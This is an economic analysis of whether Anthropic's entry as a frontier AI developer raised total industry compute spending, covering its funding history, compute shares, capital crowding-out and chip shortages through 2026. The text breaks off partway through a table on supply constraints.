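# Whether an additional frontier AI developer raises total industry spending

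## What the question asks and how total spending is counted

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Training and running these models requires compute, meaning processing capacity and the chips and data centres that supply it. By 2026, a leading developer's compute costs tens of billions of dollars a year. When another developer joins the group, its own spending is easier to see than its effect on rivals' spending. It may reduce their spending by taking investors, chips or customers from them, or it may lead them to spend more for fear of falling behind. The industry's total can therefore rise by less than the newcomer spends, by more, or conceivably not at all.

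Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the test case, and the answer bears on the company's reason for existing. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) describes a founding argument whose first half holds that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded companies reach the frontier, so it is better for such companies to be there. That is a claim about what would have happened if nobody had founded Anthropic. If the company's entry drew a good deal of extra money into the race, the claim is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic itself created part of the frontier it had to keep up with.

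### From the Series A to the public offering

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its former vice-president of safety and policy, started Anthropic in 2021. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021). Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the first funding round, a $124 million Series A, which Anthropic (2021) said would pay for "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems.

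Anthropic's next funding rounds were still small compared with later ones. Anthropic says that Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led its Series B in 2022. The round raised $580 million, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The 2023 Series C raised $450 million from investors including Google, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Research* (2023), a note by Orrick, the law firm that advised Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon began investing the same year and put in around $8 billion in instalments.

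Anthropic's funding rounds then grew much larger. It raised $3.5 billion in early 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and $13 billion that September at $183 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. Dubach lists a further $30 billion in February 2026 at $380 billion. Three months later Anthropic raised $65 billion at $965 billion, which put its valuation above OpenAI's for the first time, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) noted.

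Anthropic's public offering closed in November 2026, the same autumn that OpenAI postponed its own listing. Anthropic (2026) reports the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion before fees. The company received $91.6 billion of this and existing shareholders received the rest. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price, bringing the total to $119.5 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), which covers the first trading day, gives a lower total of a little over $107 billion because it excludes the 147 million extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Without those shares, the public part comes to $81.3 billion.

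### The additionality ratio

Crowding out is a fall in rivals' spending that the entrant causes, and crowding in is a rise that it causes. The additionality ratio puts both on one scale. Let E be what the entrant spends over some period, and ΔR the change it causes in its rivals' spending over the same period. The industry's total then changes by E + ΔR, and dividing by E gives

A = (E + ΔR) / E = 1 + ΔR / E

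A is the change in total spending per dollar the entrant spends. The figures below are invented, for an entrant that spends 10.

| What rivals do | Change in the total | A |
|---|---|---|
| Cut their spending by 6 | +4 | 0.4 |
| Change nothing | +10 | 1 |
| Add 5 | +15 | 1.5 |
| Cut their spending by 12 | −2 | −0.2 |

In the last row, total spending falls even though a company has joined the race. This can happen if a rival no longer expects to win and cancels a project that would have cost more than the newcomer's whole budget.

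ΔR is the difference between what rivals spend and what they would have spent if Anthropic did not exist. OpenAI and Google spend far more now than in 2021, but the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 would have raised their budgets even without Anthropic, so ΔR counts only the part of the increase that Anthropic caused. "Rivals" must also include companies that never came into being. If another start-up had received Amazon's billions, its spending would count as rivals' spending, and so would whatever OpenAI might have spent if the Amodeis had stayed.

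A can also vary from dollar to dollar. Google may have learned from Anthropic's first $1 billion of spending that a start-up could compete at the frontier, and spent more in response. If Anthropic already had a $30 billion budget, another $1 billion might do little beyond helping it outbid other buyers for the same chips. An average over the company's lifetime would hide this difference. No published study appears to have measured the average or marginal value of A for Anthropic, so any estimate has to rely on partial evidence.

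### Four sums and one dollar

"AI spending" can refer to four different sums, and the ratio only makes sense if E and ΔR are both in the same one.

Equity raised, the money investors pay a developer for its shares, is a poor guide to spending. According to Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. It had used only about $9 billion of its investors' money in five years, because revenue from customers was by then covering most of its costs.

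A purchase commitment is a contract to buy compute in future years. Anthropic's commitments, mostly for compute, totaled $900.9 billion in November 2026, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

A developer's yearly compute bill is what it pays to train and run its models. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts Anthropic's bill at $7.3 billion for 2025 and almost $9 billion for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts nearly $10 billion more for the third quarter in its *Leading AI companies* databases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that about $2.4 billion of the first-half sum went on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on training,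 research and internal use.

Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets, here data centres and the chips in them. Most of it comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that AI capital expenditure will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. This is far more than any developer's compute bill, partly because the buyer pays up front for several years of use and partly because much of the capacity goes to advertising systems, ordinary cloud customers and other work besides frontier AI. The owners and users of compute are largely different companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

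Now follow one dollar through these sums. Amazon buys a dollar's worth of Anthropic shares. Anthropic signs a contract to rent a dollar's worth of compute from Amazon's cloud business, and later pays the rent. Amazon spends a dollar on chips to fulfil the contract, and the chip maker books a dollar of sales. A careless analyst could add up a dollar of equity, a dollar of commitments, a dollar of compute spending, a dollar of capital expenditure and a dollar of chip revenue, and announce five dollars of investment in AI. The world has one dollar's worth of extra chips. (Real chains leak: each company keeps a margin and pays for power and staff, and the cloud provider usually has to build before the rent comes in.)

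The example is realistic. Fortune reports that Amazon has invested a further $5 billion in Anthropic on top of its $8 billion and may invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud within a decade. Every buyer in the private placement of November 2026 sells chips, memory or cloud capacity for AI. The same purchases also appear in the suppliers' accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that Anthropic's deal with Google appears in Google's filings only as part of a cloud backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars.

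Colossus 1 is an even clearer case of double counting. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built this data centre in Memphis for its own models. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. The deal raised Anthropic's compute bill by more than its entire 2025 bill, but renting Colossus 1 required no new chips. Adding the rent to what xAI paid to build and equip the data centre would count the same machines twice.

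In this report, total industry spending means the sum of the frontier developers' yearly compute bills. For a developer that rents its compute, the bill is the rent. For one inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, it is the cost of the parent's chips and power that the developer uses. If one developer rents machines to another, the cost is counted once, for the developer that uses them. The total excludes salaries and marketing.

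This choice measures the entrant and its rivals in the same unit. Its serious drawback is that Google and Meta publish no such bill. The closest figure for Google is a $16.76 billion item in Alphabet's 2025 accounts. It consists mainly of shared AI research, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that it also includes staff, legal and philanthropic costs. Hyperscalers publish their capital expenditure every quarter. This is often the best available evidence of whether the total is rising or falling, but it is not added to the total.

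### How much of the world's compute one developer uses

Because the spending figures are incomplete, the amount of compute is a better measure of Anthropic's size relative to its rivals. Epoch AI converts each company's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-centre chip. In its May newsletter, it estimated that OpenAI accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together for 15 to 20 percent. The top five developers probably used less than half. In September, Epoch AI published estimates for each of the five in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

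| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals are wide because the inputs are uncertain. Epoch's researchers describe each unknown quantity by a range, draw many random combinations and report the spread of the results. They acknowledge in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that the ranges involve some guesswork. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch widened the interval because OpenAI is a competitor. The Amazon sites that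 Epoch links to Anthropic provide a rough check. They held an estimated 500,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents, and Anthropic rents many other chips, so a total above one million is plausible.

The world total is also uncertain because new chips take time to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The median estimate of Anthropic's compute is then 7 or 10 percent of the world's working AI compute, and using the ends of the estimate's interval widens the range to between 5 and 14 percent. Anthropic's share of the group of five is larger, about 19 percent using median estimates.

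These shares limit how much Anthropic can have changed the total through its own spending alone. If its share is s, the total without it would have been lower by A × s. With a share of 19 percent and rivals that did not react at all (A = 1), the frontier developers' total would have been 19 percent lower. The reduction would have been 8 percent at A = 0.4 and 29 percent at A = 1.5. For Anthropic's absence to have halved that total, A would have to be about 2.6. For its absence to have halved the whole world's AI compute, A would have to be nearly 7, meaning that each dollar Anthropic spent led other companies to spend almost six more. Anthropic could therefore have transformed the scale of the industry only if its rivals responded by spending much more.

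The arithmetic treats a share of compute as a share of spending, which somewhat overstates Anthropic's share, at least relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic's median compute was about 68 percent of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, but its reported cloud bill for the year, $6.8 billion, was only 42 percent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or may pay less for the Amazon and Google chips that make up a large part of its fleet. However, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, so figures for December 2025 probably understate Anthropic's share a year later.

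### More spending, or the same spending sooner

An entrant can raise spending permanently or bring forward spending that was coming anyway, and data from a single year can't distinguish the two. Suppose an entrant spends 10 in each of two years, and its arrival prompts a rival to build a data centre costing 20 in the first year instead of the second. Total spending in the first year is 30 higher than it would have been without the entrant, so A is 3. In the second year it is 10 lower, so A is −1. Over both years together A is 1, because the rival's total spending hasn't changed. An observer with data for only the first year would mistake the change in timing for a large crowding-in effect.

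When spending grows fast, even a lasting difference in level amounts to a short delay. If the total would have been lower by a fraction d, and it multiplies by g each year, then the world without the entrant runs behind by

12 × ln(1 / (1 − d)) / ln(g) months.

New AI computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a world with 7 percent less of it is about one month behind. If frontier developers' total spending triples each year, a total that is 19 percent lower is a little over two months behind. Both estimates assume that the entrant did not change the growth rate. If its presence made rivals expand faster year after year, the lag would grow over time, and a figure in months would apply only to the date for which it was calculated.

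Changing when companies spend has consequences even if the total stays the same. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become roughly 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a company that buys early gets less compute for its money but can train on it sooner.

Timing also affects Anthropic's side of the ratio. Its compute bills from the start of 2024 to September 2026 total roughly $29 billion, less than half of the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the following twelve months. Any value of A based on the record so far therefore describes a much smaller company than the one now placing the orders.

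## Whether Anthropic's investors would have funded its rivals

Anthropic's investors could have put their money elsewhere, and OpenAI was the obvious alternative. The argument that Anthropic crowded out its rivals' funding is based on the premises that capital for frontier AI is limited and that the same investors supply it to every developer. In the strictest version of the argument, Anthropic's fundraising added nothing to the industry's capital, because its investors would otherwise have given all of that money to its rivals.

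The argument also depends on a third, usually unstated premise that the rivals wanted the money. If OpenAI has already sold as many shares as it wants to, an investor who can't get Anthropic shares adds nothing to OpenAI's budget.

### How much of a new dollar is extra

For a developer that sells shares, the price of capital is the fraction of the company it gives up for each dollar, so capital becomes more expensive when the company's valuation falls. A newcomer that needs money pushes this price up, which leads some investors to move money into AI from other uses and some rivals to raise less. The newcomer's money comes from these two sources, and two elasticities determine the split. The elasticity of supply, es, is the percentage by which investors supply more capital when its price rises by one percent. The absolute value of the elasticity of rivals' demand, ed, is the percentage by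 which rivals seek less capital after the same rise.

Let K be the capital that rivals raised before the entrant arrived, and let D be the entrant's new demand, which is small relative to K. If the price of capital rises by a fraction x, investors supply es·x·K more and rivals take ed·x·K less. Together these must equal what the entrant receives:

D = es·x·K + ed·x·K

Only the first term is new money for the industry. Dividing it by D gives

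share of D that adds to the total = es / (es + ed)

The table sets ed at 1 and varies the supply elasticity. The values are illustrations, not estimates.

| es | Share that adds to the total | Loss to rivals per dollar the entrant raises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | $0.50 |
| 4 | 0.8 | $0.20 |

The crowding-out argument holds in full only in the first row, where a higher price brings in no more capital. Rivals' demand matters as much as supply. If rivals need money so badly that they barely respond to its price, most of the entrant's capital is additional even when supply responds weakly. With es at 0.5 and ed at 0.1, the additional share is 0.83.

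The supply of capital is almost certainly more elastic over a year than over a week. A venture fund with a fixed sum to invest can't find another billion dollars within a week, but it can raise a larger fund next year. A sovereign wealth fund can sell bonds or property to buy more AI shares.

The formula holds investors' opinion of AI constant, so its result always lies between 0 and 1. If Anthropic's sales convinced investors that frontier models make money, those investors would have offered OpenAI more at any given price, and the true figure could exceed 1. A bad quarter at Anthropic could have made them offer less, lowering the figure.

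### Evidence from venture capital

There appear to be no published estimates of either elasticity for frontier AI, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary start-ups. *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000), by the economists Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner, used more than 4,000 American venture investments from 1987 to 1995 to test whether extra money in venture funds merely raised the price of start-ups. It found that valuations rose by 7 to 21 percent when inflows doubled, after adjusting for the start-ups' characteristics and the level of the stock market. Companies with inflated valuations did no better afterwards than others, which suggests that investors were competing for a limited number of attractive deals.

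The same result implies an ed of roughly 4 to 10 if investment doubled along with the inflows, because start-ups then took twice as much capital when it became only 7 to 17 percent cheaper. With es at 4, the additional share would be 0.3 to 0.5 instead of 0.8, so rivals would lose at least half of every dollar the entrant raised.

Applying this to frontier AI is questionable. In the venture market, cheap capital brings in founders who would not otherwise have raised any. Anthropic's main rivals are a few large companies, some of which have already promised to pay for data centres and need the money at almost any price. Their elasticity of demand for capital (ed) could easily be below 1.

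Research on public offerings bears more directly on whether one company's funding hurts its competitors. Hung-Chia Hsu, Adam Reed and Jörg Rocholl found in *The New Game in Town* (2010) that listed companies' shares fell when a competitor completed a public offering and rose when a competitor withdrew one. They attribute this mainly to the newly listed company becoming a stronger competitor, so the result is not clear evidence that capital was scarce. Matías Braun and Borja Larrain's *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?* (2009) is more relevant to whether capital is scarce. It found that large offerings in emerging markets lowered the prices of shares that tended to move together with the new ones. The effect was weaker in markets more open to foreign money. OpenAI is probably the company most similar to Anthropic, which suggests a large effect, but it may be weaker in the American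 market, which is the deepest and most open in the world.

### The same investors on both sides

In October 2024, as OpenAI was closing a $6.6 billion round, Reuters reported that the company had asked investors not to back five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that makes such a request may believe that capital is limited. It may also worry about its secrets, since an investor with stakes in two competitors learns about both. The Los Angeles Times' *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors* quotes Michael Torosian, a lawyer who advises on such deals, calling "information leakage" the real risk.

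By early 2026, investors were openly backing both OpenAI and Anthropic, although venture firms had traditionally chosen only one company in a field. The Los Angeles Times reported that Sequoia Capital, an OpenAI investor since 2021, was preparing to join Anthropic's February round. Altimeter Capital, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, was also preparing to join and planned to invest more than $200 million. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that was a partner in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project and already held a stake in xAI, was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions in Anthropic.

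The magazine Wired counted the overlap later that year using data from PitchBook, which tracks private investments. According to NDTV's report on the count, about 90 firms had invested in both companies, making up almost 42 percent of OpenAI's investors and almost a third of Anthropic's. At least 13 of the 31 investors that Anthropic named in its latest funding announcement also held stakes in OpenAI. These are counts of investors, not dollars, so a firm with a small early stake counts as much as Amazon.

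This overlap is consistent with either view of the capital pool. Suppose a fund holds $5 billion of OpenAI and $5 billion of Anthropic. If the fund had set aside $10 billion for frontier AI, Anthropic's existence may have cost OpenAI $5 billion. If it had planned to buy only the OpenAI stake and then sold airline shares to pay for Anthropic, OpenAI lost nothing. The fund's holdings are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the fund would have done without Anthropic.

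Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital backed only OpenAI, while Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst backed only Anthropic. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic's investors would have funded its rivals either, because Menlo might have bought OpenAI shares if Anthropic had never existed. Exclusivity might even increase the share of an entrant's funding that is new to the field. If all of OpenAI's investors had honoured its request not to fund rivals, Anthropic would have had to raise all its money from people who were not funding OpenAI.

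Anthropic's first backers may have provided money that its rivals would not have received. Jaan Tallinn finances research on the risks of AI, and Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. Either might have declined to fund a more commercial developer, although Tallinn had earlier invested in DeepMind. The two rounds they led raised a total of $704 million, which helped Anthropic get started but was only about half of one percent of what it had raised by mid-2026.

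### Signs that the pool can grow

The best evidence against a fixed pool of capital comes from early 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were raising money at the same time and both got more than they had sought. In January, Anthropic's round stood at between $10 billion and $15 billion and had already passed its original target, according to City AM's *Anthropic and OpenAI raise billions as LLM race accelerates*. It closed in February at $30 billion. OpenAI had sought up to $100 billion and raised $122 billion in March.

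Amazon was already backing Anthropic when it agreed to put up to $50 billion into OpenAI's March round, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say*. Two months later, Amazon put another $5 billion into Anthropic's next round, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Becomes World’s Most Valuable AI Startup at $965 Billion*. Unlike an ordinary investor, Amazon also gains a compute customer with each developer it funds. Financial investors also bought into both companies. Coatue Management co-led Anthropic's February round, and Founders Fund, MGX and Sequoia took part, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). Press reports name all four among the investors in OpenAI's autumn round.

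According to *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target* (Drecksler, 2026), investors lined up $6 billion that spring to buy stock from Anthropic's employees. The employees sold less than expected, so some buyers could use only part of the money they had set aside.

The yearly totals are also evidence that AI developers were not competing for a fixed pool of money. In 2025, OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round and Anthropic raised $16.5 billion in two. In 2026, the two companies' announced rounds, Anthropic's share sales and the first $11 billion of OpenAI's autumn round came to about $346 billion, roughly six times as much. The 2026 total includes money that investors had promised but not yet paid, and $15 billion of Anthropic's May round came from commitments that cloud companies had made earlier.

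However, this growth does not show that es is high. The elasticity measures how much more capital investors supply when its price rises, and in 2026 the price was falling because valuations were climbing steeply. Investors had become more eager to invest in AI, and they might have been just as eager without Anthropic. In that case, OpenAI could have raised its $122 billion plus some of the money that went to Anthropic.

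### OpenAI's race against Anthropic's listing

By autumn, OpenAI had ruled out a public offering in 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it needed more time to work on AI safety. It turned to private investors instead. In mid-September they offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, 2026). By the end of the month, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, excluding the new money (The Straits Times, *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*, 2026).

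Anthropic planned to list in mid-November, and OpenAI wanted to finish first. OpenAI met sovereign wealth funds and long-only funds, which buy shares to hold them, in the week Anthropic held its investor day. A Reuters report in The Straits Times cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the two companies were increasingly approaching the same investors. Some investors thought OpenAI was trying to lock in money that funds might otherwise have kept for Anthropic's shares.

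Another reason for OpenAI to hurry was that Anthropic's prospectus would let investors compare the two companies' finances, and OpenAI's looked worse. In the third quarter OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Part of the revenue gap comes from accounting, because OpenAI subtracts its partners' share of sales, while Anthropic counts the full amount when cloud companies resell its models.

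Investors resisted the valuation OpenAI wanted. *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026) reported that by 23 October OpenAI had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion but was still seeking to raise $30 billion by 30 October. Some investors were tired of AI companies' repeated requests for money, and some wanted to see Anthropic's share price before committing more to OpenAI. On the day of the deadline, CNA's *OpenAI cuts funding target by $10 billion, FT reports* reported that OpenAI was now seeking $20 billion and that some investors had reduced their allocations.

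The first part of OpenAI's funding round brought in roughly $11 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* lists Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz and a group from the United Arab Emirates among the investors in the round. On 12 November CNBC put the amount at $15 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. But the Financial Times still reported about $11 billion on 1 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. CNBC may have counted promises as well as payments. The round was still open in early December. OpenAI had given investors more time, and one financial adviser said that no wealthy clients had shown interest.

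Anthropic increased its offering by about 19 percent and priced the shares $5 above the top of its initial range. The shares closed 17 percent higher on the first day of trading, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic eleva a 93.500 millones de dólares su salida a bolsa* (2026). An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from the offering, according to عرب 48's *تراجع تقييم "أوبن إيه آي" وتصاعد الضغوط التمويلية مع احتدام المنافسة* (2026).

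### Anthropic's offering or the fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in the same weeks, which could explain OpenAI's difficulty even if Anthropic had no effect on it. By 30 October the Nasdaq index was 7.8 percent below its high of 6 October. Companies in a leading index of chip makers lost $1.6 trillion of market value in less than two weeks that month, and the shares and debt of the cloud company CoreWeave fell steeply as investors scrutinised its borrowing. According to Коммерсантъ's *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд в последнем раунде* (2026), the Wall Street Journal attributed OpenAI's weak first close to weaker interest in AI as a whole and noted poor results at Google, Amazon and Intel. The Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections then raised fears of new obstacles to building data centres.

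The order of events narrows down the causes. Americans voted on 3 November, after OpenAI had cut both its valuation and its target, so the election result can explain only the slow progress afterwards. Shares fell earlier, but investors had offered just $1.2 trillion in September, before the fall began. OpenAI's final valuation of $1.25 trillion was below what the company had asked for but slightly above that offer. The main change between September and November was in the amount of money, which both the market's fall and Anthropic's approaching offering could have reduced. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps* gives both as causes.

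Anthropic sold its shares in the same bad market. The valuation investors discussed fell from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, then to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in early November, but the offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A general retreat from AI can't be the whole explanation if investors would still put more than $100 billion into one developer. But buyers might have preferred Anthropic even if they had plenty of money for both companies, because they could sell its shares on any trading day, it gave them a full prospectus, and its losses were much smaller.

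When OpenAI lowered its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, it kept its target of $30 billion, so more expensive capital had hardly reduced the amount it wanted. The increase in expense was small, since raising $30 billion meant giving up about 2.1 percent of the company at the higher valuation and about 2.3 percent at the lower one. A week later OpenAI cut the amount and held the valuation. It apparently preferred raising less to naming a lower price, perhaps because a low valuation would have hurt its own listing in 2027. The formula assumes that the price moves until investors supply all the capital developers want, so it did not describe the market during those few weeks.

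Anthropic's share sales in November crowded out at most about 16 cents of OpenAI's funding for each dollar Anthropic raised. OpenAI first sought $30 billion and had received about $11 billion by early December, a shortfall of $19 billion. The upper limit comes from attributing that entire shortfall to Anthropic's sales, which raised $117.6 billion. If CNBC's figure of $15 billion is right, the limit falls to 13 cents. The market's fall must have played some part, so the true effect on the round was probably smaller.

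This ceiling applies only to OpenAI's private round. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have asked for more than $30 billion, or investors might have pressed it to list in 2026 and raise far more. Bankers told Reuters that several other companies had decided to delay their listings until after Anthropic's, partly to avoid competing for the same buyers. If those companies list in 2027, Anthropic will have postponed their funding rather than taken it.

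The supply of capital seems to have been elastic in the spring of 2026 and much less so in the autumn. Some of Anthropic's November buyers would probably have put money into OpenAI if Anthropic had not existed. But OpenAI was asking for only about a quarter of what Anthropic raised, so most of the money would have had to go elsewhere.

### From money raised to money spent

A rival that raises less does not necessarily spend less. OpenAI's $19 billion shortfall equals about five months of operating losses at its third-quarter rate, and the company could draw on the $122 billion investors had committed in March. Other companies also raise money on its behalf. Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, raised $20 billion in shares and debt in November, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Oracle then declared the contract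 fully funded, the article reports. The $20 billion is nearly twice what OpenAI received in the first part of its round.

The formula assumes that an entrant spends what it raises, but by June 2026 Anthropic had used only about $9 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised. If rivals had lost 20 cents (the table's figure for es = 4) for each dollar Anthropic raised, they would have lost $28 billion, about three times what Anthropic had used. If they had then cut their spending by the same amount, Anthropic's fundraising would have lowered the industry's total spending up to that point. OpenAI's record round in March makes cuts that large unlikely, and Anthropic had raised two thirds of its money only since February. Anthropic will also need much of the cash soon to meet its compute commitments.

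## Limited chips and power: when more spending buys no more compute

When chips or electricity are short, an extra buyer can push up the price of existing machines, so that developers spend more in total for the same amount of compute. This matters for the argument behind Anthropic's founding because the pace of AI progress depends on how much compute developers use, not on how much they paid for it.

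### One more buyer

Suppose buyers rent 100 units of compute at $1 each, and an entrant arrives that wants 10 more units at any price, raising demand by 10 percent. The existing buyers' elasticity of demand is 0.5, so they use half a percent less compute for each percent the price rises.

If supply is fixed, the entrant's 10 units have to come from the existing buyers. They give up 10 percent of their compute only when the price rises by 10 / 0.5 = 20 percent. Total spending therefore rises by 20 percent, while total compute stays the same.

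If the elasticity of supply is 2, suppliers offer 2 percent more for each 1 percent rise in price, so the price needs to rise by only 10 / (2 + 0.5) = 4 percent. Suppliers add 8 units and the existing buyers give up 2. Total spending rises about 12 percent, to 108 × $1.04.

| | Fixed supply | Supply elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +20% | +4% |
| Total compute | 0 | +8% |
| Total spending | +20% | +12.3% |
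| Entrant's bill | $12.00 | $10.40 |
| Existing buyers' compute | 90 units | 98 units |
| Existing buyers' bill | $108.00 | $101.92 |
| Extra spending per dollar the entrant spends | $1.67 | $1.18 |
| Extra compute per unit the entrant uses | 0 | 0.8 |

When supply is fixed, all the compute the entrant buys comes from existing buyers, and their spending still rises. They use 10 fewer units but pay $108 instead of $100, because the price rises by 20 percent while their use falls by 10 percent. If their elasticity of demand were 2 instead of 0.5, the price would rise by only 5 percent and their bill would fall to $94.50.

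The five largest frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so an entrant can also take compute from other buyers. Suppose existing frontier developers use 40 of the 100 units, and all buyers cut back by the same percentage. If supply is fixed and the entrant takes 10 units, existing frontier developers lose 4, and advertising systems, smaller AI companies and other users lose 6. Frontier developers as a group, including the entrant, then have 46 units instead of 40, although the total is still 100.

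Frontier developers can't expand forever by taking compute from other users. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and expand a third faster each year than the world total. Their share would double to 40 percent after two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry makes new chips.

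Long-term contracts change who pays the higher price. If half of the 100 units are under contract at $1, the entrant's 10 units must all come from the other half, where the price must rise by 40 percent. Total spending still reaches $120. Short-term rents can therefore rise much more than the average price.

### Signs of shortage in 2026

By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a graphics processor had risen about 30 percent that year, according to Epoch AI, which called Anthropic and OpenAI the "most likely culprits". It inferred this from how fast both companies were buying and did not measure the effect of either. Supply was growing quickly, and the world's stock of AI compute had roughly tripled in 2025, but that growth came from earlier orders and demand had outgrown it. If supply was fixed and the price elasticity of demand was 0.5, a 30 percent price rise would mean demand was about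 15 percent higher than suppliers had prepared for.

Anthropic paid these higher prices itself. It usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its long-term prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The premium isn't public, but if it was 50 percent, the $5 billion bought as much compute as $3.3 billion would have under a long-term contract. Compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter to 58 percent in the third, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. The increase reflects both additional machines and higher prices.

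Competition between developers and their suppliers, as well as price, affected who got machines. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and were unwilling to supply all the capacity it needed. This pushed it towards other suppliers and raised its costs, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). A cloud company that reserves chips for its own models limits how much compute an entrant can take from those models, whatever the entrant offers to pay. Google DeepMind is therefore better protected from losing compute to an entrant than a developer that rents its machines.

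When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from xAI, capacity moved from one developer to another. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100 equivalents, more than half the combined total of xAI's two Memphis sites at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that by the autumn the agreement had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. xAI was planning to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100 equivalents, and Anthropic's rent could help pay for that.

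### Which limits last months and which last years

How long supply stays fixed depends on what is missing.

| What is missing | Time to add more | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Installation of delivered chips | Weeks to 3 months | CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025 |
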